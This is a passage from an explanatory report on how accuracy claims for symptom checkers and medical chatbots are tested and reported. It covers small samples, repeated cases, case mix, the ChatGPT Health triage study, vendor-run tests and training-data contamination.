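McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the two middle rows. If the apps were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, so the first pattern is fair evidence that A is better. A split of 14 to 8, or a more lopsided one, happens about 29% of the time, so the second pattern is hardly any evidence. A reader who has only the two percentages can't tell which pattern produced them.

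The respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues included 50 high-risk questions, of which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Whether chance could explain the gap between ChatGPT and Grok depends on how many of the same questions they under-triaged. If Grok's 11 included all 4 of ChatGPT's, Grok under-triaged seven questions that ChatGPT did not, and two models equally likely to under-triage would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. If the two models under-triaged entirely different questions, the split is 11 to 4, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

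Pairing needs no new cases. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would. Small differences still take many questions to detect. *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's calculation that detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions. If an app maker claims to beat a rival by three points on 45 cases, the difference is only one or two cases.

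When a test ranks many apps, luck can also make equally good apps look very different. If 22 apps each had a true accuracy of 56%, and their errors on a 45-case test were independent, the best would score about 70% and the worst about 42% by chance alone. The top app's maker could advertise the 70%, but the app would probably score closer to 56% on the next test.

### Scores for subgroups

Breaking a result down by urgency is good practice, but each part has fewer cases than the whole. In the October 2025 study of red flags, for example, Ada caught 13 of 14 emergencies, a sensitivity of 92.9% with a 95% interval from 69% to 99%. Estimates of how often Ada's alarms would be right depend on that sensitivity, so they are rough too.

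A subgroup of a subgroup usually has too few cases for a percentage to be meaningful. A set of 15 emergencies may include only three children, and an app that gets one of them wrong is 67% accurate for pediatric emergencies. Anyone who divides the results in enough ways will also find some group in which the app did unusually well or badly. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the subgroups before the test and correcting the statistics when researchers use the same data to answer many questions.

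### Copies of a case are not new cases

Language models give slightly different answers each time, so researchers often put the same case to a model repeatedly. This shows how stable the advice is, and averaging the results removes some of the noise from the score. Researchers may also change a detail, such as the patient's sex, and ask again. Both methods are useful, but neither adds a new medical problem to the test. If a model fails to recognize a pulmonary embolism, asking about it 20 times may produce 20 failures that all come from one case.

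Counting repeated runs of the same case as separate cases makes a result look far more precise than it is. *GYROval* put each of its 225 vignettes to the models 30 times, which makes 6,750 runs. The answers hardly varied from run to run at the setting it used, so treating every run as an independent observation would have made the error bars about 5.5 times too narrow.

Rewording a test case adds more information than repeating it, but less than adding a new case. Miller examined a mathematics test of 250 problems, each translated into ten languages. Counting all 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Accounting for which versions were translations of the same problem raised it to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore carried about as much information as 700 unrelated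 ones.

Two quantities are enough for the correction. The first is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which measures how alike the answers to copies of one case are. It is the share of the total variation that lies between cases instead of between copies of the same case. An ICC of 0 means that two copies of a case are no more alike in their results than two unrelated cases, and an ICC of 1 means that all copies of a case always get the same result. The second is m, the number of copies of each case. Together they give the design effect:

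Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give the same information. The formula comes from medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, where patients at the same clinic tend to be similar, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* explains.

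For example, with ten copies of each of 45 cases and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 450 responses carry as much information as about 82 independent cases. With an ICC of 1, they carry as much as 45.

The correction also applies to older studies, including the 2015 one. El-Osta's 556 consultations average four per vignette, so the margin of error on Healthily's 61.9% is between 4 points, if results for the same vignette were unrelated, and 8 points, if they were identical.

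Xiao and colleagues put 150 questions to each of three chatbots twice, six to 14 days apart, and collected 900 responses. They compared the chatbots on the first answers only, so each question counted once per chatbot, and used the second answers to measure consistency. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of the questions, Gemini's for 89.3% and Grok's for 84.7%.

### The ChatGPT Health study

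*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, made headlines in February 2026 with the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The researchers tested the product from January 9 to 11, within days of its launch. They logged the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI has since replaced.

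The researchers wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, using every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 prompts, each of which the team entered in a new conversation.

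For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the answer key from published guidelines, and their independent ratings agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half the vignettes, they accepted only one level. For the other half, which included suspected appendicitis, they accepted either of two neighboring levels.

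*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, described 60 scenarios and 960 interactions and reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. A reader would naturally assume that "more than half" was based on a large share of the 960 interactions.

It came from 64 responses. Only two of the 30 scenarios had the emergency department as their single correct answer. One was a 36-year-old with an asthma attack, who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Two scenarios in two versions make four vignettes, and 16 variants of each make 64 responses. The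 supplementary tables to the paper give the count for each vignette:

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With objective data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With objective data | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| **Both scenarios** | | **33 of 64 (51.6%)** |
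| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | Both versions of each | 0 of 128 |
| **All six scenarios** | | **33 of 192 (17.2%)** |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 failures and the diabetic patient for the other five. In every failure, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It often named the danger and then discounted it, for instance by noting that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences.

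The researchers added the four textbook emergencies in the table on January 27, after a peer reviewer asked about the small number of emergency cases. ChatGPT Health sent every patient in those four scenarios to the emergency department. Pooling all six scenarios lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%.

The pooled figure isn't the true rate either. The researchers picked the four extra cases because they were unmistakable, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. Ten more textbook emergencies with the same result would have lowered the rate to 6%, and dropping the diabetic patient from the original pair would have raised it to 88%. These percentages mostly reflect how many patients of each kind the researchers included.

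The 52% also excludes 12 scenarios for which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose one of those two options in 99.5% of its 384 responses to these scenarios. Under a stricter answer key, some of these patients might have counted as emergencies, which could have raised or lowered the 52%.

### What the 64 responses are worth

The 95% interval of 40% to 63% for 33 failures in 64 responses assumes that the responses are independent. But they came from only four vignettes, each with 16 variants that had nearly everything in common. The under-triage rates for the four vignettes were 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%, so the result depended far more on the vignette than on the variant. A standard analysis of variance on these counts gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.62. The design effect is therefore 1 + 15 × 0.62, or 10.3, which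 makes the 64 responses equivalent to about six independent cases.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective cases | 95% interval for the 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 40% to 63% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 12 | 26% to 76% |
| 0.62 | 10.3 | 6 | 20% to 82% |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 16% to 86% |

An ICC estimated from four vignettes is very uncertain, which is why the table gives a range. Even a count of six cases may be too high, because the two versions of the asthma scenario describe the same patient. Grouping the responses by patient, 32 to each, gives an ICC of 0.67 and an effective sample size of about three. At that size the interval runs from 13% to 88%, so a description is more accurate than a percentage. ChatGPT Health usually failed one emergency patient and occasionally failed another.

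Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the headline to the same four vignettes. They looked up ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic variant of each, in which the patient is a white man with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care, and found that it had under-triaged one of the four, or 25%. When they tested other models, the rate also changed with the format in which a model had to answer.

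With so few patients, a single disputed entry in the answer key can overturn the result. A physician who reviewed cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient. The original team disagrees, citing guidelines under which that patient's blood gases and weak breathing are signs of impending respiratory failure. If seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours had also counted as correct, the asthma patient would have moved to the group with two acceptable answers, and the headline rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

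### The reviewer's objection and the case for a stress test

*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports. In the first round, one referee pointed out that the study's main claim rested on only four vignettes. In the second, after the model had made no errors on the textbook emergencies, the same referee remarked that it seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper suggested. The referee added that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because the 16 variants had hardly changed the advice.

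In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the 960 responses reflected the design of the experiment and were not 960 independent clinical scenarios. They kept the 52% figure but added a sentence to the paper acknowledging that nobody had tested whether the failure extended to other acute conditions. They had also dropped their original title, which referred to under-triage in "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" generally.

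The researchers defended the study as a stress test, a deliberate search for failure under difficult conditions. Another referee had objected that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that anyone can use the product at any hour, so some users will bring it emergencies. A missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary visit usually takes time and money. With millions of users, even a rare failure will hurt people. The researchers also suspected that models tend toward middling advice because extreme cases are scarce in their training data, in which case testers should look at the extremes. They argued that tidy vignettes, if anything, make a chatbot look better than it is.

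This is a good argument for running such a test and for taking the asthma result seriously. One patient is enough to show that a dangerous failure exists, and 28 failures in 32 attempts show that it wasn't a fluke. OpenAI could act on that finding without knowing how common such failures are. But a test designed to find failures can't measure how common they are, because the testers choose which cases to try. The claim about "more than half of emergencies" is a claim about frequency, but it is based on two patients.

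The study's design was well suited to another of its questions, whether a relative's reassurance changes the advice. This question calls for a paired comparison of the same patient with and without the reassurance. The copies of each vignette make that comparison possible, though they add little evidence for the 52% figure. Among the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice departed from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with the reassuring remark and in 8 of 240 without it.

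### Reassuring results from few cases

Small numbers make reassuring results as uncertain as alarming ones. The same study found no statistically significant effect of race. Among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Because the data are compatible with both half the odds and seven times the odds, they can't show that the product treats patients equally, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to the referees.

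The study's warning about suicide alerts also rests on few cases. ChatGPT Health was supposed to display a banner with a crisis line, and Mount Sinai reported that the banner appeared more reliably for lower-risk users than for those who described how they might harm themselves. The comparison involves three scenarios with a specific method and three with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, the banner appeared for only one scenario, in 16 of 32 responses for the one with a method and 23 of 32 for the one without. Two scenarios are too few to show that the alerts became less reliable as risk increased. The evidence that they were erratic is much stronger, because adding normal test results to one patient's description reduced the banner's appearances from 16 of 16 responses to none.

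The perfect result on textbook emergencies is no more reliable than the 52%, because the 128 responses cover only four patients, and the answers to copies of each patient were all the same. A vendor could truthfully advertise the result as "128 emergencies tested, none missed", and the rule of three would seem to put the miss rate below about 2%. But a product that missed 52% of such emergencies would still get all four patients right about one time in 19.

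## Which cases were chosen

The choice of test cases can affect an accuracy figure more than the choice of app. The symptom checker from WebMD, an American health website, appeared most often in the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed. It listed the correct diagnosis first in 3% to 53% of cases, depending on the study.

| Cases in the test | WebMD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emergency department patients with hepatitis C | 3% |
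| Emergency department patients with HIV (same study) | 8% |
| 34 patients with inflammatory arthritis | 19% |
| 200 primary care vignettes | 21% |
| 42 vignettes of eye conditions | 26% |
| 27 vignettes of face and mouth pain | 31% |
| 86 hand clinic patients (apparently a top-3 score) | 33% |
| The 45 vignettes from the 2015 study | 36% |
| 48 vignettes written for Australia | 53% |

Wallace and colleagues warn that some of the variation could be because different teams ran these studies in different years. That probably doesn't explain most of the variation, because the studies with the lowest and highest figures appeared only a year apart, in 2019 and 2020. Hepatitis C often causes vague symptoms or none, and doctors need a blood test to confirm it, so even a good website will do badly on patients with hepatitis C if it is given only their symptoms.

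### Three reviews, many of the same cases

Wallace and colleagues found ten studies, each with 27 to 214 patients or vignettes. Average top-1 accuracy ranged from 19% to 38%, and average triage accuracy from 49% to 90%. But the 90% is an average safety score from Gilbert and colleagues' study, and that score accepted advice one urgency level too low. Without it, the highest triage figure is 67%. Six of the ten studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, based on a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests.

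The choice of cases even affects whether tools triage emergencies more or less accurately than other cases. In two of the studies, tools were more accurate on emergencies (80% against 55%, and 63% against 30%). On eye conditions, WebMD was less accurate on emergencies (39%) than on other cases (88%).

The 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* covered 27 studies and found poor diagnostic accuracy in nearly all of those that measured it. The exception was a test on 59 students at a university health center, where agreement between the system and the clinicians was almost perfect. Most of the students had common, uncomplicated complaints.

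*Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) included 14 studies, six of them with a high risk of bias. In one study, a Hong Kong team replaced any case whose main complaint the apps couldn't accept, and acknowledged that this probably raised the scores. The review also notes that the apps tested by Gilbert and colleagues did worse on vignettes based on real calls to a British telephone advice line than on invented ones.

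These three reviews are not independent. Five of the ten studies in Wallace's review are also among the 14 in Riboli-Sasco's. Of the seven vignette studies in Riboli-Sasco's review, five relied wholly or mainly on the 2015 cases. These were the original study, its comparison with physicians, the study by Ceney and colleagues (44 of its 50 vignettes), and two Australian studies that shared a set of 48 vignettes, 30 of them adapted from the 2015 cases. Much of the published evidence on symptom checkers is therefore based on the same few dozen written cases.

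### How a written case differs from a complaint

Vignette writers usually start with a diagnosis and work backwards. One of the 2015 cases is a 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, three days of worsening breathlessness, green sputum, a low fever and a long history of heavy smoking. Every detail points toward the diagnosis. A real user might type only "coughing more than usual" and not think to mention the smoking.

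Working backwards removes the irrelevant symptoms, the missing information and the cases that fit more than one diagnosis. It can also break the natural links between facts. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chest pain with shortness of breath, which most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. If a test writer varies the ages freely for a good spread, the set will contain combinations that are much rarer among real patients.

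Cases from hospital records are real, but clinicians wrote them down, and the patients had already decided to go to a hospital. A symptom checker is for people who haven't decided yet. In the study of patients with HIV and hepatitis C, the researchers expected nearly all the cases to be emergencies because the patients had come to an emergency department. Riboli-Sasco objects that going there doesn't prove that a person needs emergency care.

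### What the case mix does to a score

A test's case mix is the proportion of each condition and urgency level among its cases. Splitting the cases equally between urgency levels gives researchers enough of each to study, but users' complaints aren't split that way. The split can affect overall accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy at each urgency level, weighted by that level's share of the cases.

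With equal thirds, the 2015 tools' rates of 80%, 55% and 33% average 56%. Suppose instead that 5% of users have an emergency, 45% need a doctor and 50% can look after themselves:

(0.05 × 80%) + (0.45 × 55%) + (0.50 × 33%) = 45%

The tools and their answers are the same, but overall accuracy has fallen by 11 points.

The 5/45/50 split is an assumption, and real data on the mix are hard to interpret. The 2019 review gives the outcomes of 1.27 million calls in September 2018 to NHS 111, the English telephone line for urgent health problems. About 23% ended with an ambulance or a recommendation to go to an emergency department, 64% with a referral to primary care or another service, and 14% with no referral. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* (Morse, Ostberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 26,646 assessments by Ada's symptom checker on the website of Sutter Health,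 a Californian hospital group. Ada rated 29% as high urgency, 51% medium and 20% low.

| Case mix | Emergency | Doctor's visit | Self-care | Accuracy of the 2015 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 test set | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Assumed mix of home users | 5% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| NHS 111 calls | 23% | 64% | 14% | 58% |
| Ada's advice at Sutter Health | 29% | 51% | 20% | 58% |

The last two rows probably overstate how urgent home users' problems are. People call NHS 111 because they think a problem is urgent. The Sutter data record what Ada advised, which may not be what users needed, and an overcautious app's logs will make its users look sicker than they are. Ada told only 1% of the Sutter users that they could safely manage at home. It advised the rest of its low-urgency group to ask a pharmacist or to see someone in two to three weeks.

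Nobody knows the true mix of cases for a given app, so a vendor should publish accuracy for each level of urgency, which lets a clinic or insurer apply its own proportions. Even with a realistic mix, the overall figure isn't safe to use alone. With the 5/45/50 split, an app that told everyone to stay home would score 50%, more than the 2015 tools, even though it would miss every emergency.

Reweighting also assumes that an app handles a real cold as well as a textbook one. Testing that assumption takes real complaints.

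### Sampling real complaints

Kopka and colleagues developed a method for this, called RepVig. The tester first names the situation the test should represent, in this case a layperson with new symptoms deciding whether and where to seek care. The tester then finds a place where people in that situation describe their symptoms. The researchers chose r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions, and downloaded 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023. Removing duplicates and very long posts left 5,388.

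People who post on a forum may have different complaints from people who use an app. The researchers therefore set a quota for each type of complaint, based on an earlier study of the symptoms people enter into a symptom checker. Of the 45 places, five went to muscle and bone pain, five to gynecological problems, four to lumps, and one each to headache and chest pain. The researchers then drew posts at random and kept those that fit an open quota, rejecting any that relied on a photo, quoted blood results, gave too little detail or came from someone who had already seen a professional about the symptoms. They had to draw 526 posts to fill the 45 places. They corrected typing errors and units but left the wording alone, and two physicians agreed on the right level of care for each case.

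In late 2023 and early 2024, the team tested 198 American laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and five chatbots (GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2) on the new cases. The table lists their accuracy on the 2015 vignettes first, then on the real complaints.

| | Laypeople | Symptom checkers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 61% → 62% | 49% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| Emergencies | 68% → 79% | 54% → 75% | 67% → 50% |
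| Doctor's visits | 68% → 73% | 61% → 76% | 88% → 95% |
| Self-care | 47% → 35% | 32% → 47% | 19% → 6% |

In the first row, symptom checkers score 19 points higher on the new vignettes than on the 2015 ones, and chatbots score 10 points higher. The case mix also changed, so the older vignettes may not have understated accuracy by that much. The published percentages imply that the new set has two emergencies, 30 cases for a doctor's visit and 13 for self-care. An app that always recommended a doctor's visit would score 33% on the 2015 vignettes and 67% on the new ones, almost the same as the symptom checkers and chatbots.

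Giving the three levels equal weight, as in the 2015 set, lowers the chatbots' score on real complaints from 68% to about 50%, which is below their 58% on the old vignettes. Their apparent improvement therefore came entirely from the mix of cases. They recommended seeing a doctor for almost everything, and the new set has more cases where that is correct.

The symptom checkers' score drops only to 66%, so the mix explains little of their gain. Other differences between the tests might explain it. Their results on the old vignettes date from 2020, so developers had three years to improve the apps before the new test. A single assistant entered the old cases, but two students entered each new one, and the researchers counted an app as correct if either student got the right advice. Only the chatbots were tested on both sets at the same time and under the same procedure.

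The ranking of the symptom checkers also changed. Drugs.com fell from first place to joint seventh, while Symptomate and Everyday Health rose from joint 11th to joint third. With 45 cases, chance alone would reorder apps of similar quality, but someone choosing the top-ranked app would have chosen a different one under the new ranking.

RepVig's sample is closer to real use than textbook cases are, but it's still selective. The researchers rejected 423 of the 526 posts they read, some for being too vague, though app users also write vague descriptions. A person having a stroke is also unlikely to post on a forum and wait for a reply. The set has only two emergencies, so the chatbots' 50% on emergencies means five correct answers out of ten. Kopka and colleagues recommend that researchers state the situation they want to draw conclusions about and sample new cases from it for each study, rather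 than treat these 45 cases as a new standard set.

### Removing cases after the test

A tester can also change the case mix after seeing the results, sometimes for good reasons. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, used a method from educational and psychological testing to shorten a set of cases. The method starts by calculating two numbers for each case. "Item difficulty" is, despite its name, the share of test takers who get the case right, so zero means nobody did. The "item-total correlation" measures whether those who get the case right also tend to do well on other cases of the same urgency. If it is negative, weaker apps are more likely than stronger ones to get the case right.

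The method discards cases with a difficulty of zero or a negative correlation. It then shrinks every symptom group by the same proportion, keeping the cases with the highest correlations. This cut the RepVig set from 45 cases to 27 when applied to the symptom checkers' results. The apps' accuracy on the short set correlated at 0.995 with their accuracy on the full set.

A high correlation between scores on the 27-case set and the full 45-case set is useful to someone who only wants to rank apps with less work, but it doesn't mean that the scores stayed the same. If every app scored exactly 15 points higher on the short set, the correlation would still be 1. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the 27 cases are part of the 45. The short set also kept only one of the two emergencies.

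Dropping the cases that nobody solves is the most dangerous step, because it can only raise the average score. All five chatbots failed the same nine of the 45 cases. Without those nine, their average accuracy would have risen from 68% to 84% with no change in their answers. Kopka and Feufel report that the chatbots rarely solved self-care cases, so dropping the nine would have hidden the chatbots' main fault, sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. The researchers kept the full set for chatbots because the method would have left too few cases.

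Sometimes nobody solves a case because the answer key is wrong. Physicians can check for this by reviewing the key without seeing the apps' answers. A vendor that removes "unsuitable" cases after a trial run should say how many it removed and give the score with them included.

### Hard cases on purpose

A representative set of cases has few emergencies, so a tester who wants to find dangerous mistakes has to choose cases likely to reveal them. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test built from mistakes that had already happened. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. The researchers, from the Stockholm company Platform24 and the University of Gothenburg, found 146 reports of errors in telephone triage between 2010 and 2021. They turned 69 into vignettes and excluded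 the rest, mainly for lack of detail.

Seven physicians entered every vignette into a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions use alongside their telephone helpline. The researchers then removed trials where the entries didn't match the vignette or the vignette was too vague to have one right answer. In the remaining 390 trials, on 64 cases, the symptom checker chose the right one of five urgency levels 91% of the time. Its advice was urgent enough 94% of the time.

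This test can't show whether the app is safer than the telephone staff, because the researchers chose only cases that the staff had got wrong. The staff would score 0% on this set however good they were in general, and the set excludes any case that they handled well but the app would have missed. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would include correctly triaged patients too.

The set also favored a cautious app. The highest urgency level was correct for 72% of the cases, and self-care was correct for none. Telling everyone to seek care immediately would have been right in 75% of the trials and safe in all of them. The researchers left out extremely atypical cases, such as a heart attack patient who reported a headache, and they accept that this raised the scores. They took the correct answers from Sweden's national triage protocol, which is also the basis of the app's rules,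 so the test partly measured how well the app follows that protocol.

The failures are more informative than the percentages. All 25 unsafe recommendations came from four cases. In two, the app didn't ask a necessary question. The other two involved children with unusual thirst or frequent urination, which can be signs of diabetes. The protocol calls for an assessment within a few hours, but the developers had deliberately set the app to allow 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs. Four cases out of 64 is a failure rate of about 6%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 15%, and the cases aren't typical of what users bring.

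A convincing accuracy claim needs both a representative set of everyday cases and a stress set of emergencies. If 5% of users have an emergency, it would take 6,000 representative cases to get the 300 emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1%. Drawing everyday complaints at random and collecting emergencies separately, with atypical ones included on purpose, is far easier. The results for the two sets should stay separate, because a pooled percentage would not show how accurate the app is in ordinary use or in emergencies.

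### Microsoft's very hard cases

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its system, MAI-DxO, on two sets of cases. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

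字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes one of the patients, who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

MAI-DxO's results on the 304 journal cases in Microsoft's test are strong evidence that it can solve difficult diagnostic problems, but they don't show how well it would handle a sore throat. Medical journals publish cases because they're unusual, so suspecting a rare disease rarely counts against a system tested on them. At home, where most bruises are harmless, the same tendency would cause many false alarms. MAI-DxO could also request laboratory results, which an app user usually doesn't have.

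The comparison with physicians is also limited because the doctors were generalists, while specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

The second set comes from a database of American emergency department visits and is closer to ordinary medicine. On these cases, MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to a still large 33. But these patients had all gone to a hospital, and neither set represents people at home with mild symptoms wondering whether they need care. Both scores also measure diagnosis, not triage advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

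### Cases the model may have seen before

Public cases can also make a language model look more accurate than it would be on new patients. If a published case and its solution were in the model's training text, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, which researchers call training-data contamination. A chatbot with web access may find the answer online.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are published with their diagnoses, as are the 2015 vignettes. Developers can also tune a system to a familiar test. Microsoft had already reported in June 2025 a score of up to 85% on cases from the same journal (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). None of this proves that contamination raised a particular score, and memorization is unlikely to explain good results on private hospital records.

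In the RepVig results, the chatbots scored 58% on the old public vignettes and 50% on the new complaints, with each level of urgency weighted equally. One would expect this gap if their training data included the old vignettes. But the chatbots did better on the new cases that needed a doctor's visit, and their lower score on the new emergencies depends on two patients. Differences in wording and difficulty could explain the gap just as well.

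A more direct check is to score older cases separately from those written after the model's training data ended. Kopka and colleagues recommend continually producing new vignettes and keeping the solutions unpublished. Their own test set, RepVig, is now in a public repository, so if a 2026 chatbot scores high on it, the cases may have been in its training data.

### Who picks the moles

Testing an app that assesses photographs involves choosing both the patients and the pictures. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed tests of skin cancer apps published up to April 2019. It included nine studies of six named apps, with 15 to 199 skin lesions per study. Clinicians chose the lesions in five studies, and patients chose them in only two. No study had people photograph their own skin as they would at home. Researchers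 took the pictures in seven studies, and the other two used archived images.

The choice of lesions can greatly change an app's measured accuracy. The original version of SkinVision rated 73% of melanomas as high risk in a test limited to pigmented lesions. In another test, which included unpigmented lesions and other skin cancers and precancers, it rated only 26% of the malignant or premalignant lesions as high risk. That figure rose to 71% after the developers recalibrated the app, and to 80% when they added a questionnaire about the lesion.

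Several studies also left out cases that were difficult for the apps to assess. In one, 90 of 199 lesions (45%) had no usable image, even after up to five attempts at each. In another, researchers took at least three photos of every lesion and excluded 31 of 195 because the app's ratings of those photos conflicted. A user who takes a single photo of such a lesion would see only one of those ratings and wouldn't know that they conflicted. A third study excluded lesions that were difficult to diagnose.

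Freeman and colleagues applied the best published figures for SkinVision, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, to a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 3% of whom had a melanoma. The app would miss four of the 30 melanomas and raise more than 200 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine would be correct. They expected real performance to be worse.

A later SkinVision study reported a sensitivity of 95%, but Freeman and colleagues found a flaw in how the cancers were chosen. About two thirds came from earlier studies in which experts had taken the photos. The other 90 were melanomas in app users who had uploaded a laboratory result after both the app and a dermatologist had flagged the lesion, so they could not include any melanoma that the app had called low risk.

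There is little newer evidence. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* reports a prospective test of SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app had a 62% to 72% chance of rating a randomly chosen melanoma as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2026 review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, concludes that current evidence doesn't support using phone apps alone to diagnose melanoma. But it still relies on the review by Freeman and colleagues, whose search for studies ended years before general chatbots began accepting photos.

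## Tests run or commissioned by the vendor

When a vendor tests its own app, it chooses the cases, the scoring rule, the doctors to compare against, and whether to publish the result. Each of these choices can raise the advertised figure without the vendor saying anything false.

### How a true figure can mislead

Selective reporting, which means publishing the good results and leaving out the rest, can make an app look more accurate than it is. Suppose an app is right 70% of the time and its maker tests it on ten sets of 50 cases. An average set gives 35 correct answers, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2. The best of the ten results is usually about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 40 correct answers, so a maker that published only that result would report 80% accuracy.

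If an app is right 70% of the time and its maker tests it on ten sets of 50 cases, each set has only an 8% chance of reaching 80% accuracy, but the chance that at least one does is 56%. The maker can then publish only that set and truthfully advertise 80% accuracy on 50 cases. Readers can't detect the selection from the 95% confidence interval, 67% to 89%, because it is calculated as if there had been only one test. The ten sets together would have given about 70%, with an interval from 66% to 74%. Selection inflates results most when tests are small. With 500 cases in each set, the best of ten would score only about 73%.

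A vendor's tests can favor its product without anyone planning it. After a bad result, the team looks for a fault in the test and runs it again, but it writes up a good result without the same scrutiny. Choosing the metric after seeing the results has a similar effect, since top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy and the rate of "safe" advice give the team four chances at a good number.

Tuning an app to its test cases is harder to spot. Developers naturally study the cases their app got wrong and fix the causes. If they then retest on the same cases, the score rises even if the app is no better with new patients. The usual safeguard is a separate set of test cases, but it becomes less reliable if the team keeps whichever version scores best on that set, because this is also a form of tuning.

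The vendor also knows which illnesses its app covers and can write test cases about only those. The app's score looks better if whoever it is compared with does badly. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* describes an early in-house test in which Babylon's symptom checker scored 90.2% on 102 vignettes, against about 75% for doctors and nurses. Babylon's researchers conceded that the clinicians may have scored low because the actors playing patients strayed from the script.

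### Babylon's 81%

Babylon made its best-known claim two years later, in a presentation livestreamed from the Royal College of Physicians in London on June 27, 2018, as Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* recounts. The main figure concerned the MRCGP, the exam that British trainee GPs must pass. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%, and Babylon's AI scored 81%, according to ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'*.

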